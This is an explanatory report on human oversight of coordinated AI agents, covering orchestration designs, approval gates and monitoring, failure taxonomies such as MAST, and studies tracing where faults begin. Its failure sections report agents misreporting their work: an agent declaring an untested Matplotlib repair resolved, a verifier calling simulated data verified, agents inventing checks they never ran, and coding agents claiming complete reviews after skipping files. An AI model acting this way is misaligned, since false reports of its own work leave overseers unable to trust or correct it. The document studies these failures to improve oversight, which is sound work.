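# Human oversight of AI agents that work together on a compound goal

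## What separates coordinated agents from an automated sequence

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses its own next actions and carries them out with tools, such as a database connection, an email account or a payment service. When several agents share a large task, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or ordinary software, splits the goal, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other agents work on their parts, write to shared files and change outside systems, often before anyone has checked their work. Human oversight means keeping the system's activity visible to the people responsible for it, so that they can interpret it and intervene. This definition follows *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government.

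Firms have automated long chains of steps for decades without agents. Such a chain is comparatively simple to oversee because someone can read and test all of it before it runs. Agents are harder to oversee, largely because of the ways they differ from such a chain.

### A fixed script and a compound goal

A fixed script runs known steps in a known order, and a program can check each output against a specification. A payroll job, for example, reads the hours worked, multiplies them by the wage and writes a payment file, and it stops if the file has the wrong number of rows. A script that includes a language model can still be a fixed script. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls systems "workflows" when their models and tools follow code paths written by a programmer. One model call might write an outline, a programmed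 check might test the outline against some criteria, and another call might write the document. An agent instead works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and plans again.

Agents are most useful for a compound goal, which a system reaches only when it has finished several interdependent parts and the parts fit together. In a hypothetical example, a firm wants to move 2,000 customers from its old billing system to a new billing service, and an orchestrator directs four agents. The mapping agent writes the price table, which matches every old plan to a plan on the new service. The migration agent copies the customer records to a test copy, checks them and switches the firm over. The notice agent then emails the customers, the billing agent charges their cards, and finally the migration agent deletes the old records. However, the mapping agent has made an error in one entry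 of the price table, recording a plan held by 400 customers as 240 dollars a month instead of 240 dollars a year.

This job differs from the payroll script in several ways that matter to supervisors. First, the agents choose their steps during the run. Nobody has specified in advance how many records the migration agent will open or what it will do with a customer who appears twice. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) gives a useful test, which it attributes to other writers. In an autonomous system, a language model determines how many model calls the task takes, whereas in a workflow the design fixes that number.

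Later steps also depend on the accumulated results of earlier ones. The migration, the emails and the charges all use the price table, so a choice made in the first hour affects all the later work.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents working under an orchestrator generally do not see the full task. For example, the notice agent may have the new prices and the email addresses without having opened an old contract.

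The orchestrator hands over authority along with work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as more than dividing up a task because it also assigns responsibility and the power to act. The paper distinguishes atomic execution, where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow job, from open-ended delegation, where the agent may set its own sub-goals and pass parts of them to other agents.

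Messages between agents are also specified less strictly than messages between conventional programs. Conventional programs exchange data of declared types, so a receiving program can reject a malformed message. Agents often exchange ordinary sentences. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that a designer can count only on receiving something of roughly the expected form most of the time, and that meaning can drift over several exchanges with no obvious error in any one of them. Designers can recover some of the missing strictness by making agents fill in a fixed set of fields, which the 2026 Gradient Institute report strongly recommends. But this catches only blanks and impossible values. The faulty price entry would pass, because it has an amount, a currency and a billing period, and 240 dollars a month is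 a plausible price for a plan.

### A difference of degree

Each of these properties is a matter of degree. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places systems on a scale from fixed workflows, through workflows in which an orchestrator agent directs the available workers as it goes, to workflows whose whole structure keeps changing. A step that depends on an earlier result does not necessarily require an agent, because a programmer or a model can write the branches and loops in advance.

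*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared workflows written in advance with step-by-step work on 650 standard operating procedures from business software. Models carried out each procedure both ways, with the same tools and in the same simulated environment. For the first method, the model wrote a complete workflow before seeing any concrete input, and the workflow then ran with no further model calls. For the second, the model made one tool call at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. Working step by step scored higher for every model, on a measure that combines fidelity to the reference procedure with the correctness of the resulting changes. The lead was 40.67 percentage points for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 15.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking and only 8.53 for Claude Opus 5 Thinking. It does not isolate the value of reacting to results, because the step-by-step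 runs also had the concrete input from the start.

The result matters more for oversight than the paper suggests. A person can read a prewritten workflow from end to end before it runs. The step-by-step runs made on average 23.2 times as many model calls, and nobody could have read the choices in them beforehand. Where the accuracy gap is small, a firm that uses a prewritten workflow gives up a few points of accuracy and gets a plan that someone can inspect.

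Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the matter of degree into a formula. Let V be the best expected score that a system can reach on a task by interacting with its environment, and let G be the best it can reach in a single pass. The task counts as agentic when

(V − G) / V > δ,

where δ is a threshold that depends on the task. If interaction can reach 0.80 and a single pass 0.20, the ratio is 0.75. The label is relative to current models, as they note, since a task that needs interaction today may yield to a single pass later.

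A multi-step pipeline is simple when its stages are stable and known beforehand, a program can check what each stage passes on, and only one component works at a time, with access to the whole original request. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which concerns customs codes for traded goods, lists less variable results, easier debugging and tighter control of cost as practical advantages of such designs. Many systems that firms sell or describe as multi-agent are simple pipelines. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found customer-facing systems in which a router passed each query, with its full context, to one specialist, which left little room for misunderstanding between agents. Deliberately connected agents were still rare, and the clear exception was coding tools that launch several workers in parallel. Simple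 pipelines can still carry an early error through to the end, but their supervisor knows which steps will occur.

The billing job could suit either an automated sequence or coordinated agents. If there are five plans and the records are clean, a programmer could write the price table by hand and script the rest. The job becomes work for agents when the old records are so untidy that nobody can list the cases in advance.

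### Agents, environment, topology and policy

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), with these parts:

- A = {a₁, …, aₙ} is the set of agents. With n = 1 the system has a single agent, and with n > 1 it is a multi-agent system.
- E is the shared environment, which the agents observe and act on through their tools.
- C is the communication topology, the set of pairs between which messages may pass.
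- Ω is the orchestration policy. It settles how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when work stops.

Each agent aᵢ in turn consists of a reasoning policy Φᵢ, in practice the language model; a set of possible actions 𝒜ᵢ, each a call to some tool with particular settings; a memory Mᵢ; and a decision function πᵢ, which the language model supplies and which turns the history so far into the next action. Leaving out the index i, one turn of the loop at step t is

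αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ).

The agent chooses each action αₜ based on its history hₜ. The environment then returns an observation oₜ, and the system appends the action and the observation to the history. The initial history h₀ contains the task as the agent received it. In a fixed script, αₜ depends only on the position t and on tests that someone wrote beforehand. When the history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the system removes part of it, so an agent late in a long run may act without some of what it learned earlier.

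The topology C has four common forms. In the table, n is the number of working agents, k is the maximum number of steps each agent may take in a round, r is the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, and d is the number of debate rounds.

| Topology | Who may send to whom | How results come together | Order of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | n × k |
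| Centralised | Orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator assigns work, checks it and merges it | r × n × k |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other | The agents debate towards a consensus | d × n × k |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator and each worker, plus some worker pairs | The orchestrator merges, and workers also consult each other | r × n × k, plus the exchanges between workers |

Four workers under an orchestrator, each taking ten steps per round, make about 80 model calls over two rounds, not counting the orchestrator's own. A single agent with the same step limit makes ten. Topology also affects results. Kim and colleagues found that multi-agent systems performed between 80.8% better and 70.0% worse than a single agent, depending on the task.

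A diagram of C doesn't show who decides, which a supervisor needs to know. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list authority as a separate element of any coordination design, alongside message routes, timing, rules for combining outputs, rules for stopping, and the response to an agent that fails. They observe that an orchestrator with specialists and a group of peers that criticise each other can have identical message routes and differ only in who may accept a result.

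The diagram also omits influence that travels through the environment. The billing job has a centralised topology, and the mapping agent never messages the billing agent, yet the billing agent charges the prices listed in the price table. Reid and colleagues therefore define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can open.

### The agents' own state and the state of the world

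As an agent works, it changes both its own state and the state of the world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) bases its theory of interruptible agents on this division. An agent's own state consists of its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. A system can always return this state to an earlier point by cutting the context back. World state is everything outside the agents that their actions change, such as databases, accounts, sent messages and payments. A system can only partly restore world state, and how much depends on the action.

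Their model contains one agent. With several, the word "always" needs a qualification because the agents also share state, meaning the plans, facts, files and messages that more than one of them reads or changes. If the firm cuts the mapping agent's context back to the moment before the faulty entry, the entry remains in the price table and in the context of every agent that has read the table since. A snapshot, which is a saved copy of state that the system can return to, therefore has to cover all the agents and their shared files to remove the error from the system. Even then, restoring the snapshot cannot undo an email that has reached a customer.

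### Where work changes hands

A run is one attempt at the goal, from the first instruction to the last action. Within it, a coordination point is a moment when work, information or authority passes between agents, or from the agents to the outside world. There are eight, in their usual order:

1. Task brief. A person states the goal, its limits and what will count as success. The firm might ask for all 2,000 customers to move with no change in what anyone pays.
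2. Division of the goal. The orchestrator breaks the goal into parts and orders them. Tomašev and colleagues would have it go on splitting until every part has an outcome that someone or something can verify.
3. Delegation. The orchestrator gives a part to an agent, together with tools and permissions. This is where the billing agent acquires the power to charge cards.
4. Handoff. One agent's output becomes another agent's input, as when the price table goes from the mapping agent to the migration agent.
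5. Merging of results. The orchestrator combines what the agents have produced and settles any conflicts between them.
6. Action on the outside world. The agents switch the firm over, send the emails, charge the cards and delete the old records.
7. Replanning. The orchestrator changes the plan or reassigns a part. The cause may lie outside the system, in a changed brief or a service that has gone down, or inside it, in an agent that has overspent its budget, failed a check or stopped responding.
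8. Declaring the work finished. A person or a program judges that the system has met the goal, and the run ends. Systems often check each agent's part and never compare the whole with the original request, a weakness that Reid and colleagues call the task verification gap.

The coordination steps do not follow a strict order. Replanning leads back to dividing and delegating work, and an agent with open-ended authority can repeat the whole series within its own part. A supervisor therefore knows what kinds of coordination points to expect in a run, but not how many there will be.

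### Forms of oversight

In principle, a person could review the agents' work at every one of these points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of an expert meeting organised by Singapore, treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. Its companion report on agents recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. These decisions can take four basic forms.

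An approval gate stops the system from taking a given action until a person, or a rule a person has set, allows it. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, as the companion report summarises it, would put gates at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users define. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says a request can arise because the designer required approval for that action, because an agent is uncertain and asks, or because the orchestrator detects something odd, such as mounting cost. An agent's question goes first to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person ever sees it. Requests from agents and orchestrators also depend on the system detecting a problem, and 240 dollars a month would not necessarily have triggered one. Gates set by the designer don't depend on detection, but they can come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting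 Systems* (2026) warns of approval prompts that arrive after the meaningful decision has already been made.

A scheduled review is a planned moment when a person inspects the work so far, whether or not an action is waiting. Someone at the firm might read the price table as soon as the mapping agent finishes it, while correcting an entry still takes only a few keystrokes. The closest pattern in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) is review after execution, in which an agent acts and then shows its results before it commits them or continues.

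Monitoring with power to intervene means that a person watches the run and can pause, redirect or stop it. Actions go ahead unless the person intervenes, whereas at an approval gate they wait until the person approves them. Monitoring therefore suits work where a late intervention still helps, and it needs a stop mechanism that the agents cannot tamper with. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

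In an audit afterwards, a reviewer examines the trace of a finished run, which is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results. This is too late to prevent errors in that run, but it can locate a cause, establish who was responsible and improve the next attempt. Scattered records make the job harder, and even a complete trace may not be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two runs can leave the same record while only one of them has kept to its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Their example is a bibliography entry with a plausible author, title and year, where only a literature search can show whether the paper exists. Similarly, the billing trace could show a price of 240 dollars a month and 400 charges that match it, and an auditor would need the old contracts to see that anything was wrong.

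## How orchestration fails, and where in a run the fault begins

An auditor who finds 400 wrong charges in the billing job is seeing the end of a chain of events. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe such chains with terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a candidate cause, such as the mapping agent's misreading of an old contract. An error is a deviation in the system's state, such as the 240 dollars a month entered in the price table. A failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was meant to, in this case correct charges for 400 customers. Much research on agent teams sorts failures by how they look in the finished run. An overseer who wants to prevent them also needs to know where the fault entered, which is often not where the failure appears.

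### What goes wrong at each coordination point

A run can go wrong at the start, even when the person's request is clear, because the orchestrator may misstate it to its workers. Wang and colleagues examined 59 failed runs of CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each question. In ten of them, the manager gave the group a garbled version of the question or a different one. Rereading the person's original request would not have revealed the problem.

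When the orchestrator divides the goal, it can assign a part to the wrong worker or to none. In the billing job, it might assign the price table, the migration, the emails and the charges, but leave no agent to compare new prices with old contracts. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured a simple form of wrong assignment. Their routers had to decide whether a task called for a tool, running code, further splitting or reasoning alone. One router matched keywords and labels attached to the task, which they regard as typical of rule-based routers in production. It chose correctly in all 16 cases where the labels fitted the task and in none of the 10 where the labels were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the task descriptions and got all 26 right, but a basic text-matching program that also read the descriptions got 24. The keyword router failed because it relied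 on the labels instead of the descriptions, and correcting most of its errors did not require a stronger model.

Agents can fail to pass on information at a handoff. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that kept trying to log in to an account using an email address as the username. The agent in charge of the phone app had learned that the username was a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. The run failed.

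Agents can also act on different versions of shared state. Suppose someone corrects the price table at noon, but the notice agent read it at eleven. The emails then quote the old price while customers are charged the corrected one, even though each agent did its part correctly. Chen and colleagues planted conflicting outputs from sub-agents in a short chain of calculations, and Sonnet 4.6 got the final result wrong in all 30 attempts.

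Merging agents' answers can lose a correct one. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier test on hard science questions in which at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time, but the combined answer only 87.4%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared. In another of their cases, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

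An agent in a simulated software company got stuck in an odd loop when it had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Wang and colleagues retell the run from its released trace. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, Mike Chen. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. The user directory and the message header both showed the mistake.

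Checks can approve whatever they are given. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In another, which Wang and colleagues take from the collection of Cemri's team, a planning agent asked for a test of a repair to Matplotlib, a plotting library. The test script opened an interactive window that nobody operated, so the only output was a message about fonts. The executing agent still reported that the problem was resolved, ending its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked it for the results, declared the repair tested and ended the run. Unlike the run with Alex Turner, which had no rule that would have stopped it, this one stopped too early.

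### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues set out to count such failures. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) began with 150 traces of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Expert annotators read the traces and built the categories from what they found. They then tested whether different people would apply the categories alike and reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues point out that this figure comes from three annotators and only 15 of the traces. A language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

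The taxonomy has 14 modes in three categories. The shares below are shares of all the labelled failures, and one run can contain several.

| Category | Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another role's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 15.7% |
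| | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state of the discussion | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of stopping conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without cause | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear instructions | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
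| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent receives advice and disregards it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks, or the check leaves gaps | 8.2% |
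| | Incorrect verification | A check passes something wrong | 9.1% |

The three largest failure modes in MAST are step repetition, a mismatch between reasoning and action, and not knowing when to stop. Together they make up 41.3% of the failures, and a single agent working alone could commit any of them. Cases where an agent outright withholds or ignores information account for less than 3%. A good part of what MAST records is therefore the ordinary unreliability of individual agents, which a team then has to deal with.

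The share of each type of failure also depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that serve different people or organisations and keep their own private state. When each agent holds its own context, lost history, conversation resets and step repetition do not arise as MAST defines them. These make up about a fifth of the MAST total. Other acts can be faithful service to one party but a failure for another.

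Cemri and colleagues also tried to reduce the failures by redesigning two systems without changing the underlying model. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, originally completed 8 of 32 small programs (25.0%). With clearer role prompts it completed 11 (34.4%), and with a new structure, in which work went back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the reviews had been satisfied, it completed 13 (40.6%). These were gains of only three and five programs. On standard coding exercises, where ChatDev already passed 89.6%, each change added less than two percentage points. On mathematics problems, better prompts raised the accuracy of the AG2 framework with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new structure raised it to only 85.5%. With GPT-4o, both changes reached about 89%.

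"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" concludes that better models alone will not remove these failures, since a badly organised group of capable people also fails. The paper's experiment partly supports this. Redesigning ChatDev without changing the model improved its results, but it still failed on most of the programs.

### Failures of communication

MAST covers whole runs, including tool use. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more closely at how agents discuss a question. They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, programming, ethics and other fields, with open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters as debaters. The agents got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round of debate.

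Language models condensed each failed debate into a short record and sorted the problems into a taxonomy with 24 subcategories under six headings:

- reasoning and understanding of the task
- communication and deliberation
- consensus and decision
- recovery and correction
- coordination
- use of tools and evidence

Human annotators who had not seen the taxonomy then described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

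Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and failures of consensus in 83.4%. Successful debates may contain the same errors, so for comparison Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without giving it the outcomes, and adjusted for the mix of subjects.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
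| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

The last two rows are specific errors within the broader headings. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were as common in successful debates as in failed ones, but the two differed in whether the group corrected them. Part of that difference is nearly automatic, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer must have left something uncorrected. The gap in coordination errors is harder to explain this way.

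In the critical second round, once the agents had seen each other's answers, reasoning errors became rarer and consensus errors more common. Groups that began with a wrong majority recovered only about a third of the time. Correct minorities lost in 13.5% of debates and won in 5.8%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. These results give an overseer reason to distrust agreement among agents, at least when they have no new evidence.

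Some of these errors can be predicted. A small statistical model that used only changes in answers and confidence, not the text, predicted premature consensus one round ahead. It caught 69% of the cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. For a language model acting as judge, both figures were 46%. However, the debates were short, and Pitre and colleagues caution that they do not represent long jobs in which agents work through files, tools and shared memory.

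### Where the fault enters: 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues study longer jobs and trace each failure back to its beginning. Most of their material comes from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs on questions that require research on the web or in files. It has 126 runs of CaptainAgent and 58 of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files, write code and use a terminal. People had already labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the step that, if corrected, would have avoided the failure.

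The sample has 29 runs of Magentic-One, 59 of CaptainAgent and 7 from the human-labelled MAST traces. Separate instances of Claude each read one whole run and filled in a record of 38 fields. The central field is the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. The instances also recorded how the error moved through the run, any evidence against it, any response to it, and the controls that could have caught it. Every step they cited must correspond to a place in the trace, so a reader can check it. They did not use the human labels.

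| Activity in which the fault entered | Runs |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal, limits and permissions | 13 |
| Planning and dividing the work | 24 |
| Carrying out a step | 34 |
| Reading and recording a result | 10 |
| Checking | 9 |
| Recovering or escalating | 4 |
| Finishing and handing over | 1 |

In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first corrupted the agents' understanding of the task: a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 25, an agent invented something, such as a fact, a search result or a check it never carried out. Some agents passed a placeholder, such as a made-up file path, to a tool, and the tool reported success.

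In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In a run of 50 steps, that would put the fault near step 9 and the failure about 33 steps later. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault began before the step that people had labelled decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption on which that step was based. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found the same pattern of early errors and late symptoms.

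In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that could have alerted the agents to the error before the failure appeared, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the fault began. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but did not change what it was doing.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. No response removed the faulty state completely, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One keeps a progress record that can detect loops, and its orchestrator often replanned when one appeared. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in another form. An overseer should therefore not assume that a problem is solved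 because an agent noticed it and replanned.

The two main systems failed differently, so a firm cannot use the averages across all 95 runs to forecast how its own system will fail. CaptainAgent's runs were short. The fault was a fabrication in 39% of them, and 20% had gone wrong before the group began work. Magentic-One rarely fabricated anything, but its runs were longer, and 90% of them contained evidence against the error.

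### Which controls would have reached the fault

For each run, the annotator listed every type of control that would have detected the deviation and been able to act on the affected state, and chose the most direct one. A task contract is a fixed statement of the outcome, limits, permissions and required evidence, made at the start.

| Control | Would have reached the fault | Most direct control |
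|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the worker did not use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stalled or endless runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules enforced on each action | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
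| Protocol for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separating trusted instructions from outside data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Saving and restoring a snapshot | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The figure for snapshots is low because a snapshot does not reveal that anything is wrong, so it hardly ever counts as a control that would have detected the fault. However, the annotator separately judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs a restore would not have helped, because the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule and the agents would have repeated it.

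Human review reached a third of the faults and was never the most direct control. This is less discouraging than it looks, because the row covers only a person who receives a packet of proposed actions and evidence and can veto or escalate the actions. A person can also write the task contract, or do the judge's work by reading the evidence that the agents overlooked. In the billing job, someone with two old contracts beside the price table would be an excellent independent judge, but a poor one with only the mapping agent's summary.

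The same applies to judges that are themselves models. Let W be the event that a worker's output is wrong, and V the event that the verifier accepts it. The chance of a wrong output getting through is

P(W and V) = P(W) × P(V | W),

where P(V | W) is the rate at which the verifier accepts outputs that are in fact wrong. Overall accuracy can hide a bad value. Suppose that a worker gets 10 of 100 outputs wrong, and the verifier accepts all 90 good ones and 8 of the 10 bad ones. The verifier has judged 92 of 100 correctly and let through four fifths of the errors. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge adds most value when it reads evidence the worker did not use, since a judge with the same inputs is likely to miss the same things.

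These percentages are judgements, based on finished traces, about what a control "would have reached". Nobody reran the agents with the control in place. The sample also contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often an independent judge would raise false alarms in good runs, which a supervisor would have to answer.

A language model produced all the annotations, and Wang and colleagues report no check of agreement with human annotators. The best outside comparison is with the decisive steps in Who&When. The annotated origins fell within one step of these in 59% of runs, and only 11 of 88 came later. The model rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 records and moderate in nearly all the others. The study left out seven traces because they were too long to read in one pass, and oversight is hardest for very long runs.

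The study's most serious limit for questions about approval is its setting. The runs involved no human participants, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show what an approval gate before a payment or an email would have caught. Its evidence concerns faults in plans and beliefs, which arise well before such a gate.

### Why the symptom is a poor guide to the place

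The annotators also gave each run its MAST labels, 2.9 on average, so symptoms can be compared with origins. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. In each case a check had passed something wrong, but the check needed depended on where the fault began. Someone had to ask for the source of an invented fact, whereas finding a corrupted handoff meant comparing the task the agents were solving with the task the user had set.

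The other labels were no more precise, since each of the ten common modes traced back to between 4 and 11 combinations of activity and affected state. Bad planning was among the three most frequent origins of each mode. A manager who learns that most failures are verification failures might add another check at the end of the run, even though the fault is usually in a plan or a list of facts near the beginning. MAST is still useful for its original purpose, counting how often each kind of failure occurs.

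Naming the responsible agent does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues report that the best automatic method tested on Who&When found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. The human labels can also mislead. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and another agent, mostly the web-browsing one, in 21, so an overseer who trusted their labels would have looked for a fault in the browsing agent. A text search found these crashes, so this result does not depend on the annotating model.

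### Do better models remove these failures?

The runs behind MAST and Who&When used models that are now old, and no published study appears to have repeated either count with the strongest models of late 2026. Newer work suggests that better models avoid some of the failures, especially those where an agent has to work carefully through a list or cope with a visible breakdown, but that they improve much less at handling wrong information that looks right.

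*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) shows the clearest improvement. It tested six models on decisions about manufacturing batches. Three Claude models answered all 54 of their attempts correctly and OpenAI's o4-mini answered 17 of 18, while the older GPT-4.1 mini got 12 of 18 and GPT-4.1 only 7. In an audit of repeated runs, the two GPT-4.1 models accounted for 13 of the 15 failures. In nine of those 13, the agent gave the first item on the list as its answer, and in four of the nine it had already retrieved the winning value. This is the same failure to use evidence seen in the 95 runs, and stronger models seem to have fixed it here. However, the test covers an agent's use of tools and includes no handoffs between workers.

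Chen and colleagues found less progress when they planted faults in a chain of dependent calculations. The table shows how often three models from 2026 or shortly before still reached the correct final result. Each entry is based on 30 attempts.

| Planted fault | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 33% | 10% | 20% |
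| Sub-agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts prematurely | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models did the calculation by hand when a tool failed, but when the context was wrong they carried the wrong value forward, and retrying only delayed discovery of the error. Opus, the largest of the three, did no better than the others on ambiguous instructions. Recasting the same calculations as a loan approval changed some of Sonnet's rates, and its recovery from tool failures fell to 70%, but the order of difficulty stayed the same.

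The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros are partly due to the design, since a corrupted value in such a chain always spoils the final result. An agent in a real job might be able to look the value up again. The billing agent, for example, could in principle open an old contract if it had a reason to doubt the price.

Other recent work points to the same problem without planting an error in a closed chain of sums. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of coding agents assigned files to review. The agents skipped assigned files in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. An incorrect price of 240 dollars a month is an example of a plausible wrong value.

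An agent that can call on a stronger model for help may still ignore its advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the MAST labels to the failures that remained when one model could consult another, and found that ignored input and incorrect verification were the most common. On software repairs, better timing of the consultations could remove one bottleneck but expose another, in which the working agent received good advice and did not use it. Ignored input was much less common on customer-service tasks.

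## How an error spreads from agent to agent

Most errors enter a run early but don't become apparent until late, which gives other agents time to build on them. How far an error spreads depends on which agents receive it, how readily they accept it, and whether anything removes it along the way.

The simplest calculation covers only the number of chances to go wrong. If a run has N steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and the steps do not influence one another, then all of them succeed with probability rᴺ. For 30 steps that are each 98% reliable,

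0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Nearly half of such runs contain at least one wrong step. Raising the reliability of each step to 99% makes 74% of runs error-free, and raising it to 99.9% makes 97% error-free.

This assumes that nothing corrects the errors. If a check repairs half of the errors before they matter, steps that are 98% reliable become effectively 99% reliable, and 74% of runs succeed.

It also leaves out dependence between errors. Thirty steps with a 2% error rate produce 0.6 wrong steps per run on average, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, about 45% of runs contain one, usually only one. At the other extreme, a single misreading at the start spoils all 30 steps in 2% of runs, and the other 98% have no errors. Far more runs succeed in the second case, but every step of a failed run is wrong, so no correct step remains to contradict the wrong ones. Agents that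 share files and messages are somewhere between these extremes.

### Parallel workers and a hub

Suppose that n workers do separate parts of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability p, and a hub that receives all the parts catches a share d of the errors. A worker's error then survives with probability p(1 − d). If one surviving error is enough to spoil the job, its failure rate relative to that of one agent that fails with probability p is

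F = [1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ] / p.

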